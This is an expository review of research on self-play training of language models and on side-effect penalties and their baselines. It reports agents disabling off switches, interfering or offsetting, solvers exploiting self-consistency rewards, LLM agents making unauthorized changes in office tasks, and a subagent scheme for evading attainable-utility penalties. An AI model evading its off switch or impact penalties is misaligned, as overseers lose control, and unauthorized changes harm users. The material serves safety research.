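Some methods don't use datasets of prompts and responses. Instead, a proposer writes tasks and a solver tries to solve them. Both are usually the same network with different instructions. The tasks can become harder as the solver improves.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the roles Challenger and Solver. The Solver gives several answers to each query the Challenger writes, and a reward model scores them. The Solver's reward for an answer is measured against the average for that query. The Challenger gets a higher reward when that average is lower. For example, if the average is 2 for one query and 6 for another, the Challenger's update uses +2 for the harder query and −2 for the easier one.

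Nonsense is also hard to answer well, so both roles have a KL penalty toward the fixed initial model. With one reward model, this penalty was not enough, and the Solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when code didn't help. The researchers therefore had the initial model grade each exchange from 0 to 7 for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful answer, and added the grade to both roles' rewards. The Challenger could no longer benefit simply from making the Solver fail.

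They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with its starting version on AlpacaEval. They counted ties separately, so a model no better than the starting version would win about a third of the comparisons. After self-play, the model won 40.1% of comparisons without the added grade and 40.6% with it, close to the 40.9% for reinforcement learning on a dataset of prompts. When self-play followed reinforcement learning, the win rate rose to 43.1% with the grade but fell to 40.0% without it.

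"Data-free" describes only the prompts in this training. The reward model comes from outside the loop, and the initial model is both a KL reference and a grader.

### Filtering tasks and checking answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested which outside checks keep this kind of training stable. Its Proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and its Solver predicts what the program will print. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model plays both roles.

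The researchers varied three parts of the training:

- **The task filter.** With the filter on, a task enters the training pool only if the program runs twice without failing and prints the same output both times. With it off, any task in the right format enters.
- **The Solver's reward.** A grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency reward is the share of the Solver's 16 answers that agree with the one being scored.
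- **The Proposer's reward.** This is the share of eight attempts that the Solver gets wrong. The grounded version checks them against the real output, and the other version against the output that the Proposer claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one integer value. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

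| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |

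In Python, every run that used the filter learned, and every run without it collapsed, whatever the rewards. All the runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.01, which did not prevent collapse in the runs without the filter.

With a self-consistency reward, 16 identical wrong answers each get the full reward of 1. GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, so nothing pushes the Solver away from the error. Without the filter, the Solver reached this state within about 200 steps. Bad tasks made the problem worse because the Solver's answers agreed most easily when there was no clear right one, so the reward favored the tasks that the filter would have removed.

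Grounded rewards failed for a different reason. Some programs print a different output each time they run, for example because Python can change the order of words in a set. A correct prediction for one run may be wrong for the next, so even checking predictions against the real output teaches the Solver little.

The artificial language has no such programs, and grounded rewards prevented collapse there without the filter. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is sufficient without filtering therefore holds only for Python and similar environments, where a task may have no stable answer. The improvements in the artificial language are uncertain, because each accuracy was measured on only 150 test problems.

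The filter is itself a form of grounding because it depends on the same Python interpreter as the grounded reward, though it never tells the Solver the right answer. The experiment therefore compares two uses of an outside check, and using it to select tasks worked better than using it only to score answers.

Without the filter, a grounded Proposer made a self-consistent Solver collapse faster in Python. Pu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner tasks, which let the Solver agree more quickly. Another possible reason is that the grounded Proposer gets the most reward when the Solver's answers are all wrong, which gives it an incentive to find tasks where the Solver agrees on a wrong answer. The effect may not be general, because in the artificial language the run with a grounded Proposer ended with higher accuracy than the run without one.

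Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the failed tasks through the filter, using self-consistency for the Solver and the Proposer's own claims. Admitting 5% lowered test accuracy only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but it widened the gap between the Solver's reward and its true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but only 0.4% when 40% were. Even then, an average over a wider range of tests remained slightly above its starting level, so engineers who track only a broad average could miss the collapse.

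Even with a strict filter, improvement eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the Proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the Solver had learned what it could from the old ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the checks that self-improving systems use by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by running code, then reward models and other learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. The strongest demonstrated improvements tend to come from the most reliable checks, though the survey presents this as a qualitative pattern. Reliable checks don't guarantee stability, however. The survey cites a study by Lin in which models learning to write code improved and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes to almost zero,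 even though real tests determined the reward.

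## Baselines for measuring side effects

A penalty for side effects can cause new ones if it compares the world with the wrong baseline. In small simulated worlds, agents trained with such penalties took a person's sushi off a conveyor belt to keep the room as it was, or rescued a vase and then let it break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems. Researchers have hardly tested these baselines on language-model agents.

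### Three baselines

A side-effect penalty subtracts β · d(s; s′) from the task reward, where d measures how far the actual state s is from the baseline state s′. Designers choose s′ and d separately. Unlike the baseline b in a policy gradient, s′ does not cancel out, because an action's effect on d depends on s′. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this kind of baseline serves to measure the agent's impact, not its performance.

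Let s_t^(k) be the state at step t if the agent had acted normally for the first k steps and done nothing since. The usual baselines are:

- Starting state, s′_t = s_0: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction, s′_t = s_t^(0): the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction, s′_t = s_t^(t−1): the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

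Suppose the agent moves a chair at step 1, a person opens a window at step 2 while the agent waits, and the agent closes a door at step 3. The chair, the window and the door now all differ from the starting state. Only the chair and the door differ from the inaction baseline, because the person would have opened the window anyway. Only the door differs from the stepwise baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and explained what each baseline assumes. The starting-state baseline assumes the world is already arranged well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange it well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people would.

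Two of these baselines also need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues use an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests an empty string for a system that writes text.

### Interference and offsetting

In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so even a tiny penalty can decide which route is better. With the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent does best by knocking the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive because the person would also have eaten the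 sushi if the agent had done nothing.

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In the vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline on every remaining step.

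Suppose this deviation costs 2 per step and the agent rescues the vase at step 3. Suppose also that the stepwise baseline charges 2 each time the agent changes the vase's fate. The total rewards are:

| After the rescue | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the vase in safety | 50 − 18 · 2 = 14 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| The agent puts it back, and it breaks at step 6 | 50 − 3 · 2 = 44 | 50 − 2 · 2 = 46 |

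With the inaction baseline, the agent gains 30 by putting the vase back. A weaker penalty doesn't solve this, because if the penalty for deviation is p per step, putting the vase back avoids a total penalty of 15p, which is positive for any p above zero. The agent has already collected its reward for the rescue, and nothing else in the objective favors an intact vase.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. Here a reference point that moves with the agent's behavior gives a better incentive than one that ignores it. The stepwise baseline still has problems, for example when doing nothing is dangerous.

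Naiff and Goel describe one intermediate choice, in which an agent commits to a plan for several steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Such an agent could still have a reason to offset its effects within the period, but not to undo what it did long before.

### Measuring the deviation

Counting physical changes would not work as a deviation measure, since every action rearranges huge numbers of atoms. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which significantly changes the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass. Researchers have therefore looked for measures closer to what people care about, such as which states the agent can still reach.

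The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γ_r^N ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the discount factor γ_r is at most 1. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.904, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r = 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting there, and distance makes no difference.

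The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). It equals 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

Suppose a room has three vases, and a state records only which of them are broken. The set of states S then has size |S| = 8, and the agent can reach all of them when every vase is intact. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, so with γ_r = 1 the relative reachability penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. Unreachability is 1 in all three cases.

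Attainable utility uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, 𝓡, instead of a set of states:

d_AU(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ_r | V_r(s′_t) − V_r(s_t) |

V_r(s) is the maximum discounted reward that the agent could earn from state s under reward function r. Breaking a vase lowers V_r for any reward function r that favors intact vases. With one reward function for each state, attainable utility is roughly the same as relative reachability.

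As defined here, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. Designers can make either choice with either measure. Turner and colleagues count gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch, disabling it increases the reward the agent can attain, because a shut-down agent can't earn any. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But penalizing gains also discourages desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge.

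### Inaction rollouts

A simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase.

An inaction rollout solves this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V in the deviation measure with a weighted average over all later steps:

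RV(s_t) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V( s_{t+k}^(t) ), for k = 0, 1, 2, ...

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, and the vase will break two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. With γ = 0.99, the actual state has a rollout value of 1 − γ², or about 0.02, and the baseline state has a rollout value of 1. The penalty is therefore about 0.98 instead of zero.

Rollouts also change the penalty for disabling an off switch. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a shutdown due in two steps unless the agent disables the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, the agent can attain a discounted total of 250 if it disables the switch now. If it does nothing now, it can still attain 249 by disabling the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1 without rollouts, but about 250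 with them, because the baseline then ends in shutdown.

### The baselines compared

Krakovna and colleagues tested every baseline with each of the three deviation measures. A simple agent learned by trial and error in the sushi, vase and box environments. In the box environment, the shortest route to the goal pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Scores are averaged over 20 random seeds and range from 0 for the undesired behavior to 1 for the desired one.

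Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi environment, 0.98 in the vase environment and 0 in the box environment, so only the box environment needed a penalty. The other two tested whether a penalty would do harm.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
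| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Fail if discounted | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Fail, with one exception | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail or mixed | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

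Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because its penalty is the same for both routes. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can never return to the starting state, and the penalty is always 1.

The only version of relative reachability that avoids offsetting has no discounting and counts only losses. The agent can always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty to offset. But this version also ignores every other reversible change, however inconvenient, such as moving all the furniture into the hallway. When attainable utility counted only losses, it avoided offsetting some of the time. Krakovna and colleagues think this mixed result was probably because learning had not converged.

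For each penalty, the researchers tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure the agent could not see. Designers normally have no such measure, so they might not find a good β even where the passes show that one exists.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built a method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), around the stepwise baseline. The agent maximizes

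R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) | / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The division makes λ easier to interpret. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so every Q_i(s, a) falls to zero and the fraction equals 1. If the goal is worth 1, the agent gets 1 − λ for reaching it, so it never reaches the goal when λ is above 1.

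They tested AUP in five small worlds, where the agent had to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on its belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

Most of the agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions, which contained no information about these side effects. In the crate world, five were enough.

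| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
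| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Among the agents with a penalty, the one that blocked the pallet was interfering, and those that put the vase back were offsetting. The off-switch failures have other causes. Some penalties missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch, and others counted only losses. Relative reachability did worse than AUP in these tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

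Turner and colleagues found that an agent using the starting-state version of AUP disabled its off switch, but in a similar world, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best β for each penalty, while Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 for this result and found that their agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

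### SafeLife and random worlds

In all these tests, a simulator could compute exactly what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When the world is random, doing nothing could lead to many different outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) dealt with this in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. It earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone, though they are easy to destroy. Some levels contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random.

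To score side effects, they use a distribution of states as the inaction baseline:

1. Run the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then record the next 1,000 states.
2. Record 1,000 states after the end of the agent's own episode.
3. For each type of cell, calculate how often it occupies each square in the two samples.
4. Find the cheapest way to turn one set of frequencies into the other by moving cells around. This cost is called the earth mover's distance.

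Moving a cell one square adds 0.20 to the side-effect score, moving it five squares adds 0.76, and adding or removing a cell adds 1. A slightly displaced pattern therefore counts as much less damage than a destroyed one. If the world is not random and the agent changes nothing, the score is exactly zero. With spawners, which generate cells randomly, chance alone produces a score of about 10% of the average number of these cells, and this error shrinks as the samples grow.

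Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, they tried a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with spawners, this penalty favored destroying the spawners over letting them create new cells, another case of interference. It also made the agents disturb the yellow patterns more.

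*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. A neural network trained on 100,000 frames of random play compresses each view of the board into one number, which is used as the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP and a starting-state penalty with ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO).

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward | Starting-state penalty |
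|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher than PPO's | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build patterns with spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

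Nothing changes by itself in the first three tasks, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. This is why the simple penalty did well on side effects there, and why only the last task tests its choice of baseline. The two penalties also use different deviation measures, so the table does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

AUP allows more reward partly because it charges little for changes the agent can quickly reverse. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, Turner and colleagues prove that the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

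(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

These experiments use a discount factor of 0.97, so the limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step, about 9 for ten steps, and 33 for a change it can never reverse. An agent therefore incurs only a small penalty for pushing a crate aside, whereas the starting-state penalty increases with every cell out of place.

Surprisingly, a single arbitrary auxiliary reward works. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can help detect the damage. But they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. With a large enough λ, the agent stopped moving. The main tests used the same levels as training, and side effects tended to increase when the agent had to learn more levels.

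### Language-model agents

Recent work with these baselines still uses small simulated worlds. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, used a stepwise baseline in grids where an agent can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal led through the occupied vat. Without a penalty, the agent smashed it and freed the person 98.7% of the time. With the side-effect penalty, it freed the person only 0.3% of the time, because the baseline correctly counted a smashed vat as a change, whether smashing it was a rescue or vandalism. Adding a reward for the other person's well-being raised the rate to 99.8%.

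There is very little work that applies such baselines to language-model agents. The only experiment so far appears to be by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who adapted AUP for choosing an agent's actions, not for training it. One of their tests used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each available action, and five copies of a smaller Claude model rated it on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The system then chose the action with the highest value of

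U(s, a) − λ · Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0) |

U is the usefulness rating, q_i the rating from overseer i, and a_0 the baseline action. After each step, λ rose if the action had caused an avoidable violation and otherwise fell slightly, to keep violations near a target rate. These are the averages for one game over ten runs:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
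| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty cut violations substantially, with little downside until the target became strict. But these games have no option to do nothing, so a_0 was the available action that another call to Sonnet judged to have the fewest violations. This baseline depends on a judgment about which actions are wrong, and inaction baselines are meant to avoid such judgments. The 0% rate in the last row is true by definition, because only violations beyond those of the safest action counted.

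*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a theoretical extension of AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. It defines doing nothing as an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is, so the reference point is the agent's current belief about that state. In a world that changes by itself, this would count outside events as the agent's impact, much as a starting-state baseline does.

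Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that most other research on language-model agents measures side effects only in tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the internal ticket. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

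This benchmark compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) is closer to a starting-state baseline, because an agent passes only if it makes the required changes and preserves the relevant parts of the existing state. In a simulated office where only the agent changes anything, the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical, so the difficulty is deciding which changes the user wanted. A list of permitted changes specifies this, but someone has to write one for every task.

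Another approach is to label actions in advance. Kovalenko and Redchych have each software tool declare whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a similar set of labels and cites relative reachability as a precedent. Labels are much easier to use than a simulation of what would have happened otherwise, but a fixed label can't reflect circumstances, such as whether a deleted file has a backup.

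## Baselines that the agent's own actions shift

The stepwise inaction baseline did best in the small simulated worlds, but it stops counting damage after a single step. The penalty therefore gives an agent no reason to stop harm it has already set in motion. The original inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to stop it, but also a reason to undo the task itself. Both baselines fail when doing nothing is dangerous. A similar problem arises when designers judge a system by a person's preferences and the system can change them.

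### How past harm enters the baseline

If the agent does nothing at a given step, the actual state and the stepwise baseline are identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the agent did before.

Suppose an agent tips over a plant on the third of 20 steps, and the penalty is 1 for each step on which the plant is down but would be upright in the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the total penalty is 18 if the agent leaves the plant down and 1 if it picks the plant up on the next step. With the stepwise baseline, the total is 1 either way. If the deviation measure also counts gains, picking up the plant adds 1 to the stepwise total.

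Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case in which an action causes harm later. An agent has to go to a store, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Suppose the trip takes five steps, the penalty depends only on the vase, and there is no discounting. The agent opens the door at step 1, and the vase breaks at step 2 unless the agent closes the door at that step.

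| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes it, only losses count | Closes it, gains count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty of 1 when it opens the door, because the simulated future from an open door contains a broken vase. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. At step 2, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes time, so the agent leaves it open.

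Rollouts capture the delayed effects of a single action, so they can deter an agent from taking that action if the agent has an alternative. They don't help when the task requires the action and the harm depends on what the agent does next.

Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that a rollout includes a robot's jump but not its preparations for landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead of inaction. In the door example, if the penalty counts only losses, an agent that plans to close the door would incur no penalty for opening it. But this works only if the agent sticks to its plan, because leaving the door open at step 2 would still incur no penalty.

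Another possible fix is to refund the penalty when the agent prevents the harm. But a refund for preventing default outcomes would also reward the agent in the sushi restaurant for keeping the dish from the person who was about to eat it.

### The dispute over offsetting

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on its conveyor belt are both forms of offsetting. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) discusses the difference between them. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase alone, because saving it was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline creates an incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes it.

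In the post's more serious example, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and once it is moving, doing nothing takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. Braking at the light doesn't remove that penalty and may even add another, because it changes the default outcome.

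Krakovna prefers to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work. In the earlier vase example, suppose the agent gets 3 for each step on which the vase is safe, instead of 50 for the rescue. The penalty is still 2 per step. Leaving the vase safe for 18 steps now earns 18 · (3 − 2) = 18, while putting it back after three steps earns only 3.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

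- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough for the agent to accept other side effects of keeping the task complete.
- Many tasks have no clear finished state and instead earn rewards along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The third objection is the most worrying for a safety method. In the example, each extra step is worth 1 to the agent, so it would lose 17 if it were shut down right after the rescue.

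If such a reward is impractical, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the vase example, the baseline restarts just after the rescue, when the vase is safe, so putting it back counts as damage. In the door example, the agent receives no task reward before it reaches the store, so the baseline still starts with the door closed and the agent has a reason to close it.

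Restarting the baseline at each reward works only if rewards are rare. If the agent receives one at every step, this becomes the stepwise baseline. Damage done before a reward also enters the new baseline, so Vika recommends rollouts at each restart to penalize effects that have not yet appeared.

The stepwise baseline is also easier to use with standard reinforcement learning because it depends only on the previous state. The inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, too. Designers could avoid this complication by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction once, at the start.

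Lindner and colleagues propose a causal approach, in which the agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This requires a causal model of the environment and a task with a definite goal. Naiff and Goel add that timing matters, because people may have made decisions that rely on an old change. Demolishing a bridge that a town has used for ten years would do harm, even though closing a door seconds after opening it is harmless.

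### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The paper with the door example bases its penalty on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. When the current task ends, the agent gets an extra reward for how quickly it could complete a randomly chosen future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. In the basic version, a task that would take n steps is worth γ^n, where γ is the discount factor.

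This basic version encourages interference. If a person eats the sushi, future tasks involving sushi become impossible, so the agent does better by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a second, imaginary agent that starts from the inaction baseline. The real agent gets the reward only when both have completed the future task:

γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps from the actual state and n′ the number from the baseline state. If the agent saves the sushi, it might be able to complete a sushi task in three steps, but the task earns no reward because it is impossible from the baseline state. With γ = 0.9, a vase task that takes seven steps from the actual state and five from the baseline state earns 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48, or zero if the agent has let the vase break. The reward therefore favors closing the door without favoring interference.

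In a world without randomness, this method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world, doing nothing maximizes the extra reward, so only the current task can give the agent a reason to act. The exact method avoided both interference and side effects in small worlds, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural network that approximated the method left an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

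### When doing nothing is dangerous

In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. At every step, doing nothing would crash the car. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no stepwise penalty, because the crash would have been worse.

A measure that counts gains penalizes the agent for preventing a crash. Suppose a crash would rule out 80 of 100 possible future tasks, and spilling coffee would rule out one of those 80. If the agent drives safely without spilling the coffee, it can do 80 more tasks than in the baseline, where the car crashes, so its penalty is 0.80. Spilling the coffee reduces the penalty to 0.79, and letting the car crash reduces it to zero.

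The inaction baseline avoids this if the car starts out parked. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver on a highway, and then doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. They conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, which experts may have to design for each task.

Krakovna disagrees about the purpose of a baseline. In the future-task paper and the comments on her post, she describes it as a filter for outcomes the agent did not cause. If someone would have died even if the agent had never been switched on, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable for a robot in a house that does not depend on it, but not for an agent that is already driving, because its failure to steer would cause a crash.

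A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent normal behavior and using that as the stepwise baseline. The penalty would then measure how far the agent departs from ordinary driving. Someone would still have to make sure the simpler policy was safe.

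### Incentives to remain inactive

Even when inaction is safe, both inaction baselines can make it too attractive. In a chaotic world, even walking across a room might change next month's weather, so any action could produce a very different world from doing nothing. A strong penalty therefore keeps the agent from ever acting, while a weak one lets it act but may penalize a hurricane that the agent caused about as much as a different pattern of clouds. Lindner and colleagues add that agents that predict better are more susceptible to this problem, because they foresee more of these consequences.

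Leaving out irrelevant details helps only partly, since even a coarse description of the world may include the weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two specific futures. If the agent's walk across the room leaves the chance of a storm next month at 20%, the agent incurs no penalty, even if the walk changes whether the storm happens.

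But Krakovna and colleagues want the opposite when a person entering a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person is going to knock it over, and should not break it itself otherwise. An agent that always stopped the person but broke the vase itself 10% of the time would leave the vase's chance of breaking at 10%, so comparing probabilities would miss both problems. To catch them, designers would have to compare each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events, which they can't normally do outside a simulator. In a chaotic world, that comparison would again penalize almost everything.

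### Building another agent

An agent incurs no stepwise penalty when it does nothing, so it could build a second agent and let that one act. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong argued that such a subagent could defeat AUP, which penalizes changes in attainable utility.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to reach a button eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's attainable utility is 0.9^8, or 0.43. The agent builds a robot and programs it to stay out of the way if the agent heads for the button, and otherwise to pursue the agent's main goal by any means. If building the robot takes the agent no further from the button, the agent can still reach it in eight steps and incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing, and its penalty stays at zero whatever the robot does.

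Rollouts make this harder, because the simulated future includes what the robot does while its builder is idle. The robot must then keep the builder's attainable utility at the right level. It can do this by promising to take the builder to the button in exactly eight steps if asked, though the builder never asks. The robot must stay close enough to keep the promise, but it can otherwise act freely.

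Naiff and Goel report that, in general, subagents can evade a penalty for gaining abilities, provided the first agent does not control them, but not a penalty for losing abilities. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses both gains and losses once the subagent is active. The problem is not limited to robots, because an agent could persuade a person to act for it. A penalty on changes to a fixed list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, does not depend on who causes the changes, so with the original inaction baseline it would also count a subagent's effects.

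Turner replied with a change to AUP. The new penalty uses the agent's own reward instead of auxiliary goals and applies only when the agent becomes able to earn more of that reward. To avoid the penalty, a subagent would have to limit its builder's ability to earn the reward the builder wants. But the penalty no longer covers a broken vase that has nothing to do with the agent's task.

Armstrong found a way around this version too. The builder can program the subagent to hold the builder back for one step if construction finishes on time, but to start work at once if construction finishes a step late. Working and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so no single step of construction looks like a gain. Turner accepted that this problem remained but expected a better design to solve it. The argument shows that a zero penalty does not guarantee a small impact, though a real agent would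 need considerable skill to exploit this loophole.

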